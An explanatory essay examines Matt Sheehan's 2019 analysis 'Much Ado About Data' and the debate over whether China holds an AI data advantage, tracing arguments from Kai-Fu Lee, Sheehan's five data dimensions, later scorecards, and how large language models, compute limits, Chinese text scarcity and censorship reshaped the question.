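# Matt Sheehan's "Much Ado About Data" and the claim that China has an AI data advantage

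## Why did people think China's data would decide the AI race?

*Much Ado About Data* is a short analysis comparing the data that China and the United States can use for artificial intelligence. Matt Sheehan wrote it as a fellow at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which published it on 16 July 2019. He disputes the data advantage claim, which holds that China will lead in AI because it has more data than the United States. Sheehan argues that data has five dimensions and that each country is ahead on some of them. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as the first China correspondent of the World Post, and then led MacroPolo's research on Chinese technology. He is now a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the author of *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), a book about the ties between China and California.

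By 2019 the claim that China had an AI data advantage was close to conventional wisdom, and it followed fairly naturally from how AI systems worked at the time.

### How AI systems learned in the 2010s

Most commercial AI of the 2010s relied on supervised learning. A developer collects training data, which consists of examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs with the name of the person in each, sentences with their translations, or old loan applications with a note of who repaid. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings, called parameters. It guesses the answer for an example and compares the guess with the right answer. A mathematical procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. After millions of rounds, the parameters capture patterns that link inputs to answers, and the developer tests the program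 on examples that were not in the training data.

Attaching answers by hand is slow and costs money. Internet companies could get them more cheaply from their customers. Each time a shopping app shows someone a product, it records whether that person buys it or scrolls past, which gives the company one more example with the answer attached. A company with more users therefore had more training data at almost no extra cost.

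Sheehan explains that more examples help because no single correlation reliably predicts an outcome, so a system has to combine many weak ones, and it needs a lot of examples to do so. For example, if one in ten people who buy a tent later buy a camping stove, a shop that estimates this share from 100 tent buyers will typically be off by about three percentage points. With 10,000 buyers, the typical error falls to 0.3 points. (The typical error is the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of buyers.) The larger sample also has enough records to study narrower groups, such as tent buyers under thirty in one city.

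By the same formula, a hundred times as many records cut the error only tenfold, so each extra user reduces it less than the one before. The data also has to suit the task, since no number of tent sales records will help a computer recognise faces.

### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Kai-Fu Lee did the most to turn all this into a forecast about nations. Lee became known for his doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, then set up Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and ran Google's China business. He later founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that has put the vast majority of its money into China. His book *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018 and reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list. US senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China. The Wire China also calls the book ghost-written, but Lee made the same case at many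 conferences, so there is little doubt the argument is his.

The argument starts with Lee's view that researchers had already made the great breakthrough, deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks of simple calculating units. He thought the remaining work was to build it into products, and called this a move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He told a Fortune conference that the contest was now over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better", as Barrett reported in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018).

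If that is right, brilliant researchers matter less than they used to. Lee granted that America had more of them, and at an Asia House conference in Singapore he put the number at eleven times China's. But Pressman and Chandler (2018) write in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* that implementation needs competent engineers, not geniuses. Lee said in Singapore that "there is no data like more data." Once a company has enough competent engineers, more data keeps improving the product, while slightly better talent helps little.

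More users produce more data, which improves the product and draws still more users. A company that gets ahead this way tends to stay ahead, so Lee expected AI to produce a few enormous winners. China had over 800 million internet users, well over twice the US population, and many companies competing fiercely to serve them.

Lee also thought China had more data on each user because people there did so many everyday things on their phones. They used apps to pay for things, order meals and unlock shared bicycles, and each use left a record. Lee said in Singapore that China had ten times as many takeaway meals as the United States, 50 times the mobile payments and 300 times the shared bicycles.

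The fifty-fold gap in mobile payments largely reflects phones taking the place of cards. Americans in 2018 were paying by card instead, and card companies keep records too. In an interview with CBBC Focus, a magazine on business with China, Lee said that Tencent and Alibaba, the two giants of Chinese mobile payment, held over a hundred times more data than PayPal but only "probably ten times" more than Visa or Mastercard. Ten times is still a lot, but the stronger part of his case is probably that Chinese super-apps could link different kinds of data about the same person. A card network records the amount and the shop, whereas a super-app could connect the payment to that person's dinners, taxi rides and doctor's appointments.

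Lee summed this up at a forum in September 2018 by saying that if data were oil, China would be Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) also reports his forecast there that China would catch up with the United States in AI technology within five years. The comparison appears in the book too, and it became much better known than the reasoning behind it.

Lee also made a concession that was less widely repeated. When asked in Singapore what the next big breakthrough might be, he named driverless cars that work everywhere, and then a way to train AI with less data, which he said "would also neutralise China's advantage." So Lee knew that his forecast depended on AI continuing to need huge amounts of user data and on nobody inventing a different way to build it.

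Lee's argument has another weakness, which his audiences seem to have noticed less. The loop describes a company and its product. Meal orders make a meal-delivery app better at delivering meals, and it is easy to believe that Chinese firms would build excellent consumer apps this way. The argument was therefore strong as a prediction about which companies would make money from AI. But it shows that a country would lead in AI only if data from one business is useful in others, or if consumer apps decide which country leads. The comparison of data to oil makes this extra premise easy to miss, because oil works in anyone's engine.

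### From a bestseller to Washington

People kept making the claim after Sheehan tried to correct it. In August 2020 the Belfer Center published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was then chairing a national commission on AI for Congress. They warned that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within the decade. They called China the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity, citing Lee's *AI Superpowers*, and mentioned that Lee had guided Allison around Beijing's technology district.

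Allison and Schmidt also adopt Lee's distinction between discovery and implementation. If the coming decade is one of implementation, they argue, the decisive asset is "quantity of quality data", and China is ahead both in collecting it and in having cheap labour to clean it. If the big advances come from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the United States has the advantage because it can recruit from the whole world. Lee had made the same concession, but Allison and Schmidt state it more fairly than most people who repeated the claim.

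They also pointed to the role of government. Beijing, they wrote, had given four leading face-recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs, while San Francisco was banning the technology. They said American AI faced "headwinds", including a culture that values privacy over security, laws that make large datasets hard to compile, and the threat of antitrust action against the biggest technology companies.

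Some of the evidence for this view is thin. Allison and Schmidt repeat an unnamed investor's estimate that Chinese face-recognition firms have a million times more images than their American counterparts. If the Chinese firms had 1.4 billion images, the American firms would have only 1,400, which cannot be right when Facebook alone holds far more. Allison and Schmidt also write that people willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling five to one in China, while Americans split evenly, and they present this as a sign of how the two publics feel about surveillance for health and safety. But the survey they cite asked about sharing data "in exchange for benefits or rewards", which seems closer to joining a loyalty scheme than to accepting surveillance. In China 38 per cent were willing and 8 per cent unwilling; in the United States the figures were 25 and 23. The difference is real,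 but the five-to-one ratio leaves out most Chinese respondents, who were neither willing nor unwilling.

Matt Pottinger and David Feith, two former officials of the first Trump administration, made a different version of the claim in a November 2021 New York Times essay, *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War*. They also begin by comparing data to oil, and they quote Xi Jinping making the same comparison in 2013. But they care less about how many people use Chinese apps than about which way data flows. Chinese laws of 2017 and 2021 gave the party access to private data and then control over whether it could leave the country, so Tesla and Apple had to build separate data centres in China. Meanwhile, they argue, Beijing was buying, hacking and otherwise gathering data from abroad, and Washington was doing almost nothing to stop it. They proposed blocking large flows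 of sensitive American data to China and sharing more data among allies.

That is a serious argument about espionage and leverage, but a weaker one about AI, because Pottinger and Feith assume that data will "fuel" algorithms and give no example of a Chinese system that improved because of a data law. The state can also control data without engineers being able to use it. Xi had just forced Alibaba and Tencent to hand their data over to state-controlled third parties, and Pottinger and Feith themselves expected this to make the companies less innovative.

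### Who already doubted it

Several specialists had objected before Sheehan published. On 7 June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who wrote a newsletter translating Chinese writing on AI, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The transcript is titled *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Ding objected that people talked about "AI" as a single thing, when it covers everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms. He argued that China led in some parts of AI and trailed in others. It was ahead in face recognition, helped by data-sharing between the police ministry and private companies, and perhaps in processing the Chinese language. The United States was ahead in driverless cars, many business uses, and the basic software that everyone else built on. It was home to the main developers of 66 per cent of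 the world's open-source AI software, compared with 13 per cent for China.

Ding made two points about data, both in answer to a question about cybersecurity. The first was that Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had gathered a great deal of data on real roads, but millions of its miles came from simulation. If computing power can generate useful examples, having more phone users matters less, and the Chinese advantage "may be muted in the future". He also doubted that datasets belong to nations in any simple way, since American universities work with Chinese partners on Chinese patients' health records and publish papers from them. A commissioner, Michael Wessel, replied that the Americans could use such data only under the Chinese government's control. Ding agreed, which weakens the example somewhat.

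The point about simulation is the more important of the two, though it has limits. Simulation works where someone can write down the rules of what they want to imitate, as with roads or board games. In 2019 nobody could simulate people's tastes, such as what a family in Chengdu would like for dinner. Ding's evidence that China leads in face recognition is also weaker than it looks. He cites 900 Chinese patents on face recognition in 2017 against fewer than 150 American ones, but he explains a few pages earlier that subsidies inflate Chinese patent counts and that applicants file abroad only 4 per cent of the applications they first file in China.

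Another witness that day, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, was much more worried about China than Ding was, but even she told the commission that the data advantage "can be exaggerated" and that the value of data depends on the application. She was concerned about particular fields, above all medicine and genetics, where companies such as the Chinese sequencing firm BGI were amassing records that might matter a great deal. Her view that data can give China an edge in specific uses, which have to be named, seems the most defensible version of the claim that anyone offered in 2019.

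Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was more concerned with the claim's effect on American law than with who would win. The usual story at the time, which Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) summarizes before questioning it, was that privacy protections held Americans back while a surveillance state gathered whatever data it liked. *The Myth of China's Big AI Advantage*, a June 2019 paper Sacks co-wrote, called the comparison of data to oil "seriously flawed" and warned that fear of falling behind China could scare policymakers away from privacy legislation. She repeated the warning in the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, a news report on Sheehan's piece. She told the newspaper that computing power, talent, mathematics and the kind of data available may matter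 just as much as the amount, and that the myth was helping "to bolster arguments against privacy regulation in the US."

The claim that China had a data advantage did not lead everyone to the same policies. Allison and Schmidt's list of headwinds, a year later, follows much the same reasoning she had in mind, but they did not ask for weaker privacy laws. They advised Americans to recognize the challenge, recruit talent from the whole world, build on the reach of English and of American platforms, and cooperate with China where neither country can manage alone. Pottinger and Feith believed in the data advantage and wanted *tighter* rules on where American data could go.

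Ding also disputed the idea that Chinese people don't care about privacy. In an interview a week before Sheehan's piece appeared, he distinguished between privacy from the government and privacy from companies (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). Chinese citizens had little privacy from the government, but as consumers they were wary of firms that were careless with their data, and Ding thought AI companies would have to protect it better if they wanted to last. Even Lee partly agreed, telling CBBC Focus that he expected China to adopt its own version of Europe's data protection law, though probably a weaker one. He also pointed out that selling personal data was already a crime in China.

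## What did Sheehan argue, and how strong was the argument?

Sheehan starts his MacroPolo piece by comparing data to labour. China has a huge number of workers, but he notes that economic development depends just as much on the quality, structure and mobility of the workforce. He thinks data works the same way, so you can learn about as much about a country's AI from its number of internet users as you can about its wealth from its number of workers. This is a better comparison than the one with oil, because it allows for data that is plentiful but not much use.

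MacroPolo had already published an early form of the idea online. *The Data*, a page in its interactive project about Chinese AI, lists breadth, depth, quality and diversity as features of data. (The project is called ChinAI but is separate from Ding's newsletter of the same name.) On another page, *What's Next*, the think tank promised a written analysis of each topic, and *Much Ado About Data* appears to be the one on data. Sheehan renamed breadth as quantity, added access, and asked which country was ahead on each dimension.

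### The five dimensions

Sheehan judges quantity, the volume of data, by counting users. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion. With 800 million internet users at home, Chinese companies could grow faster without going abroad, but few had succeeded in other countries, so American companies could potentially reach more users. The South China Morning Post reports that he judged quantity a tie.

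Sheehan puts China ahead on depth, meaning how many aspects of each user's behaviour a company records. American internet companies knew what people searched for and liked, but Chinese ones also knew about their meals, bicycle trips and appointments. MacroPolo's *China's AI Revolution Advances, One Mobile Payment at a Time* (2017) gives fuller evidence, reporting that about 91 per cent of American consumer spending took place offline, where the internet giants were "largely flying blind". A bank deciding on a mortgage looks at a few crude measures, such as income and credit history, but Alibaba or Tencent could add details of how the applicant shops, travels and borrows.

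This argument about lending was a theory, with no evidence that the extra detail predicts who repays. It also depended on Alibaba and its payments affiliate, Ant Financial, pooling their data freely, which MacroPolo thought "probably safe to assume".

Sheehan gives the United States the lead on data quality because American data was more accurate and American organisations had put far more of it into consistent, machine-readable formats. He gives the example of Chinese officials who might train a program on past pollution figures to predict days of extreme smog. If the figures were false, the program would learn false patterns. A program can also learn to diagnose illness from a consistent digital database, but not from thousands of handwritten slips.

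He gives no measurements for any of this. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) published some figures on hospitals a month later in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a comparison of China, the European Union and the United States for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. More than 96 per cent of American hospitals used certified electronic records in 2017. In China 48 per cent had basic ones in 2012, though the share may have passed 90 per cent since. But in 2015 only 30 per cent of American hospitals could find other providers' records and exchange records with them. Sharing was probably worse in China, where patients often had to carry printouts from one hospital to the next. So American hospitals did have a lead, but Sheehan's phrase "enormous head start" looks too strong for it.

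He also puts the United States ahead on data diversity, because its population is varied and its biggest companies have users worldwide. A program trained on a billion Chinese faces will be excellent at recognising Chinese people, he writes, but may work poorly in Ethiopia or Norway.

That December the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a large test of face-recognition programs that partly supports his argument. NIST measured false positives, in which a program mistakes two different people for the same person. The rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for East Asian and for West and East African people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, but some programs developed in China showed the reverse. NIST did not test what caused this, though it suggested training data as one possible explanation.

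The same test complicates Sheehan's verdict, however. American programs had high rates of false positives for Asians, African Americans and Native Americans. The last two groups are part of the domestic diversity he counts as an American strength. Developers in a diverse country evidently don't always build programs that work equally well for everyone in it.

Sheehan makes one exception to the American lead. Chinese companies had deep data on people with very different incomes. These people ranged from the Shanghai elite, whom he compares to rich Singaporeans, to poor farmers in Guizhou, a province he likens to parts of Indonesia or India. He thought this data might help the companies in other emerging markets.

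Sheehan gives China the advantage in access, by which he chiefly means access to data from public spaces. Chinese cities had dozens of "smart city" partnerships with companies such as Alibaba, which received data from traffic and security cameras. Face-recognition start-ups worked with the police and gathered hundreds of millions of face scans, which helped the authorities track the Uighur minority. Sheehan warns that "perception often outstrips the reality", because many cameras had no AI and many of the rest could not store their data properly or combine it with other systems. Vanian notes that the FBI also had a large database, with more than 640 million faces, compared with over a billion in China's.

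Access is the dimension with the best later evidence. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese face-recognition firms that won contracts from public security agencies. They used each agency's capacity to collect surveillance video to estimate how much data its contract offered. Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more *commercial* software than firms with data-scarce ones. Both kinds of contract brought money and a prominent customer, so those benefits alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Sheehan was therefore right that access gave Chinese firms something valuable, at least in face recognition.

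### What he expected to change

Sheehan called his verdicts a snapshot and ended with forecasts. TikTok and other Chinese apps had recently become popular abroad, and if that continued, Chinese companies would gain in data quantity and diversity. Government incentives to use AI in the public sector were likely to raise the quality of Chinese data by improving how officials structured and stored it. American companies were gaining depth, because Apple was promoting mobile payments and devices such as Amazon's Alexa were recording more of what people did offline.

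He thought another change, reinforcement learning, might matter more than all of these. In this method, a system tries actions and receives a score for how well they worked, so it produces its own training examples. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, had used it to master the board game Go by playing against itself. If such methods proved widely applicable, Sheehan wrote, they could make data less important and advanced chips or research talent more valuable.

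These forecasts are cautious. They include no dates or amounts, and two are conditional, so later events can show only whether he had the direction right.

### Do the dimensions add up to a winner?

With one tie and two wins each, Sheehan's comparison looks like a draw. But he gives the dimensions no weights, and without weights there is no total. Suppose each country scores one point for a dimension it leads, multiplied by the importance of that dimension. China's overall lead is then

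depth + access − quality − diversity,

where each word stands for a weight. Anyone who thinks depth and access matter more will find China ahead, and anyone who prefers quality and diversity will find the opposite. The verdicts also leave out how large each lead is.

Adding the dimensions together may also be the wrong way to combine them, because poor quality can cancel out any amount of quantity. If the labels in a dataset are random, a million more examples are useless. Sheehan seems to have known that he had not measured much. He called the assessments "relatively subjective" and asked readers to suggest ways of quantifying each dimension.

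His figures for quantity count users, which are a poor measure of usable data. The South China Morning Post describes WeChat's users as almost all Chinese, yet China had only a little over 800 million people online. Either the 1.1 billion includes many duplicate accounts, or the two figures count different things. Even if both companies' totals are right, the gap between them matters less than it seems. Going from 1.1 billion users to 2.3 billion cuts the typical sampling error by about 31 per cent, but with 1.1 billion users, the error in estimating a habit that one person in ten has is already below a thousandth of a percentage point. Extra users at that scale help mainly with rare cases and with groups that the smaller dataset misses, and Sheehan counts those under diversity.

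He also switches between comparing companies and comparing countries. Facebook's data belongs to Facebook, and an American start-up or the Pentagon can't simply use it. The same confusion affects his comparison of depth. Castro and colleagues point out that Americans use Postmates, Uber and Expedia for things that a Chinese user can do without leaving WeChat. So part of China's lead in depth comes from one company holding records that are split among several in the United States. This gives Tencent a real advantage, but the difference in what all companies in each country record is probably smaller.

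The labour analogy could have helped here. Workers are mobile if they can move to jobs where they are more useful. Data is mobile in the same sense if it can move from the company that collected it to another company, or from one use to another. The national version of Lee's argument depends on whether data can move in these ways, but Sheehan's access dimension deals mostly with cameras in public places.

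None of this makes the data advantage claim sound. Sheehan did not show that the two countries were level, but to answer the claim he only had to show that the number of users does not settle the matter and that China trails in other important respects. He did so convincingly, though he relied more on examples than on measurements.

### The leader depends on the task

Ding went further and doubted there is a general answer. In McKinsey Global Institute's podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that data is "always application-specific", so having the most mobile phone users doesn't help with driverless cars. He also describes an article about a Chengdu company that discussed how AI could help inspect knives on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1 per cent, compared with as little as 0.2 or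 0.3 per cent for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. A program that finds flaws in knives needs pictures of flawed knives, which having more WeChat users won't provide.

Applying Sheehan's dimensions to two tasks shows how much difference this makes. The last two columns are rough judgments, as his were.

| Dimension | Sheehan's general verdict | Recognising Chinese faces on street cameras | Translating between many languages |
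|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tie | China | United States |
| Depth | China | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| Quality | United States | Probably China, because police photographs come with names | Unclear |
| Diversity | United States | Hardly matters beyond China's own population | United States |
| Access | China | China | Hardly matters |

China comes out ahead on facial recognition and the United States on translation, and both results are clear without any careful weighting of the factors. Depth doesn't matter for either task, because knowing what people had for dinner doesn't help a system recognise faces or translate text. China's records are generally patchier, but it has the advantage in quality for facial recognition because its police have a labelled photograph of nearly everyone. The American lead in translation would be much less clear if the task covered only Chinese and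 English.

So the dimensions seem more useful as questions to ask about one task than as a way to rank countries. This fits Sheehan's own examples, many of which concern a particular use, such as diagnosis or smog forecasts.

Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) soon reached a similar view in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that neither country has a general advantage in data, and that analysts can judge strengths only for specific sectors, applications or enterprises. They add that having data may matter less than policies that make it available and help combine it. The American armed forces, for instance, have sensors all over the world but keep much of what they collect in separate systems or in unusable form.

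*Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, applies the same reasoning to military AI. CSET concludes that China's access to commercial data is unlikely to give its military an operational advantage, because military systems need data from the environment in which they will work. For example, traffic data from civilian cars would not help a self-driving tank cross a shelled landscape, according to The Batch, an AI newsletter.

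CSET also suggests asking which country first has data ready to train a given application, a more practical test than counting data. Data is ready once it is stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and adapted to the task, so a country with a large amount of raw recordings could easily lose to one with a smaller, well-prepared set. This argument is strong for weapons but weaker for surveillance, where the police and commercial firms want programs that do much the same thing.

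The simpler story still appeared in October 2020, when RAND's commentary *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* opened with the worry that data, rather than elite researchers and faster computers, now determines who uses AI best.

### A scorecard with numbers

Sheehan had asked for measurements, and the Center for Data Innovation's comparison, published in August 2019, comes closest to supplying them. Castro and colleagues gave data 25 of the 100 points in their scorecard and divided these among eight indicators. Where they had comparable figures, they gave each region points in proportion to its share of the total. Otherwise they ranked the three regions and gave half the points to the first, a third to the second and a sixth to the third.

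| Indicator | Points available | China | United States | Leader in total | Leader adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadband subscriptions | 4 | 394 million | 110 million | China | European Union |
| People using mobile payments | 3 | 525 million | 55 million | China | China |
| New data from connected devices (terabytes) | 3 | 152 million | 69 million | China | United States |
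| New "productivity data" from organisations (terabytes) | 4 | 684 million | 966 million | United States | United States |
| Electronic health records | 2 | Third | First | United States | United States |
| High-resolution maps | 2 | Third | First | United States | United States |
| Genetic data | 2 | Second | First | United States | United States |
| Fewest regulatory barriers | 5 | First | Second | China | China |

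In total, China scored 11.6 points, ahead of the United States with 8.1 and the European Union with 5.4. After adjusting for population or workforce, the United States led with 11.0 points to China's 7.9 and Europe's 6.2. The totals are usually the better guide for training AI, because a program learns from all the examples it gets, regardless of the country's population. At first glance, then, the scorecard supports the data advantage claim more than Sheehan did.

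But the result depends heavily on which measures are included. Without broadband subscriptions and mobile payments, which mainly count people, the United States would lead by about 7.2 points to 6.7. The ranking method also understates some large American leads. By 2017 more than 15 million American consumers had bought genetic testing kits, compared with 300,000 in China, yet this fifty-fold gap contributed to an American lead of only 1.0 point to 0.7. In mobile payments, China's lead was less than tenfold, but China received 2.5 points to America's 0.3.

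The indicators also count Americans with broadband but leave out the foreign users of Facebook and Google, who were the reason Sheehan called quantity a tie. Castro and colleagues mention Facebook's global reach in their discussion but don't score it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an Indonesian's Facebook account counts as American data. It should count when the question is about Facebook's products, but it is irrelevant to a question about American hospitals.

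China led in data but scored only 32.3 points overall on the scorecard to America's 44.2, because the United States led in talent, research, business development and hardware. Castro and colleagues still thought China's data advantage could grow. They agreed with Sheehan that China's data was often badly structured and hard to share, but saw this as untapped potential. That is a fair challenge to his verdict on quality, since a government can pay hospitals and city offices to improve their records. But some of the obstacles were Beijing's own choice. Chinese law requires a licence for mapping, and by January 2018 only 14 organisations had one, so no other company could make the maps that driverless cars need.

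## Did user data matter once large language models arrived?

User data turned out to matter much less than Lee expected. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers of these models start with text that anyone can read, so data from China's hundreds of millions of mobile-payment users gave them little help.

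### What the models learn from

Developers first collect web pages, books and computer code, and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage and is then corrected, as in supervised learning, but nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the answer. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

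Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, many written by experts. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train it on problems.

Payment and bike-share records are poorly suited to training large language models. A record such as "18 yuan, noodle shop, 12.41 p.m." may be useful to a lender or a meal-delivery app, but training on a billion of them will not make a model better at drafting a contract or fixing a program.

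Some user data is more useful. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026. He writes in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) that labs inside big technology companies use data from the company's other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube. He thinks ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices are at least as good as what Google and Apple have. The biggest Chinese and American companies would then have roughly equal user data, while independent Chinese labs would have nothing comparable.

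### Why more text needs more compute

Data is also of limited use without compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two for the model's prediction and about four more for the correction. With compute fixed, a developer who doubles the amount of text has to halve the size of the model.

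Until 2022, most developers spent extra compute on bigger models and barely increased the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers should instead increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion for the best results. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as the older Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

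Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb. At that ratio, training compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute should build a model about a third as large and train it on about a third as much text. Under this rule, a country short of chips can't make up for the shortage by collecting more data. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

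Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the 2022 rule suggests. The rule gives the best model for a given *training* budget, but a popular model also costs a lot to run, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B is the same size as Chinchilla but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). By the formula, that took nearly eleven times as much compute. So developers want more text than they did in 2022, though they still have to pay for the compute to use it.

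### How scarce is Chinese text?

The figures for Chinese text vary because they measure different things. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3 per cent of global web content, compared with nearly half for English. The 1.3 per cent figure comes from W3Techs and is a share of websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten million.

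*Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an essay on the American commentary site Hot Air, puts Chinese at 5.2 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, against 43.2 per cent for English. Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages that many developers start from. English has nearly 38 times as many websites as Chinese but only about eight times as many archived pages, and the second ratio is the better guide for someone training a model.

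People also quote 1.3 per cent as the Chinese-language share of model training sets. This may just be the figure for websites, misapplied to training sets. No single percentage could describe all training sets, because each developer filters the web differently and chooses its own mix of languages.

The Chinese share of websites was 4.3 per cent in 2013, according to the same essay. Chinese people still write plenty, but much of it is now inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, whose owners don't share it with other developers. The state has also closed some of its own archives. China's top court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023.

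The shortage hurts more on some tasks than on others. Algebra and programming are much the same in every language, and Chinese developers can train on English text too. In 2025, Xu even argued in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that these developers had an advantage. He said they could use the global web and had the Chinese web almost to themselves, because the leading American labs had stayed out of the Chinese market. The shortage probably matters most for questions about China itself, such as how its courts treat a particular kind of dispute.

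Beijing is now trying to increase the supply of training data. Chen's *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (2026) describes a national effort to build corpora (organised collections of text), training datasets and technical standards. On 5 July 2026 the party newspaper Guangming Daily devoted a full page to the subject. Analysts see language data as a "more winnable" contest than chips. This seems right, because a government can reopen its court archives much faster than it can build an advanced chip industry.

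The effort could also affect foreign models. The Nightly, republishing a New York Times article, describes a study in *Nature* in which American chatbots gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The researchers think the models rely heavily on state media for their Chinese text. If so, whoever supplies text in a language where little is available gains some influence over every model trained on that language.

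### Expert-made data

Xu also found that China lacks a developed market in expert-made data. In the United States, companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate data, then sell the results to AI labs for millions of dollars. One team told Xu that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work too poor to be worth the time. His evidence comes from a single trip, but the people he spoke to would be the customers for this data.

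Allison and Schmidt counted cheap labour among China's strengths. It helps with drawing boxes around cars in photographs, but much less with finding the mistake in a tax opinion, which requires a tax lawyer.

Xu thinks China could close this gap fairly easily, because the business needs little capital and will grow once labs are willing to pay. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. But the China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

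In a 2026 podcast, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan said his "pushback" on the data advantage claim had always been that American corporations owned well-structured data and were already using it. They had run digital databases for decades, while many Chinese firms had grown quickly with little business software. This corresponds to the quality dimension in his 2019 piece. Having such data matters a good deal to a company that wants AI to work with its own records, but much less to a lab training a model on the public web. Sheehan also said he had worked a little on Lee's *AI Superpowers*, the book whose argument he was answering.

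### Did censorship hold Chinese models back?

In 2023 several people expected the Chinese state to be a bigger obstacle than any shortage of suppliers. Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, argued that Lee had failed to foresee large language models and that censorship would stop China from making the most of them. In *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, he reasoned that these models can only be as good as the text they are trained on. Censors had removed the Tiananmen protests, much of the Cultural Revolution and many other subjects from the Chinese internet, so Chinese models would be trained on a narrowed and distorted record, and he wrote that China would end up with "small language models."

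Roach admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely. He cited Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. It gave China 2 points out of 35 for limits on online content, while the average country scored 20. He also pointed to the disappointing first chatbot from Baidu, the Chinese search company.

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that seemed likely to make things worse, since they would have required developers to guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of their training data. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of CSET predicted that Chinese groups would struggle to assemble large enough datasets. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), thought the demand for "true and accurate" data and outputs might be impossible to meet.

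Ding was less worried about the draft. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, he said that Beijing often softens its drafts and would probably do so again. He expected that censorship of the models' output would be the lasting burden and might push companies away from public chatbots and towards business software.

Sheehan was right about the draft. Beijing relaxed the rules because it was worried about falling behind, according to RSIS, a Singapore graduate school where Sheehan spoke on the subject. In the 2026 podcast, Sheehan said that China's leaders had decided their policy leaned too far towards control, and that they had given the state's main economic planning agency a bigger role in it.

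Developers also learned to satisfy the censors without giving up performance. In *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, a University of Tokyo paper on innovation and censorship in Chinese models, Ito and Takaguchi measured how often models avoided sensitive questions. Their results suggest that Chinese developers were working to raise scores on general language tests while also making their models avoid sensitive questions more reliably.

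*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, June 2026) ran under the line "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." The order of events doesn't show that regulation helped, but it counts against Roach's prediction. Roach was probably wrong to treat all text as equally important. A model can become very good at mathematics and programming without training on an honest account of 1989, and Chinese developers could also train models on foreign text. His argument is stronger as a warning about the answers Chinese models will give on Chinese history and politics.

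### DeepSeek-R1 and self-generated data

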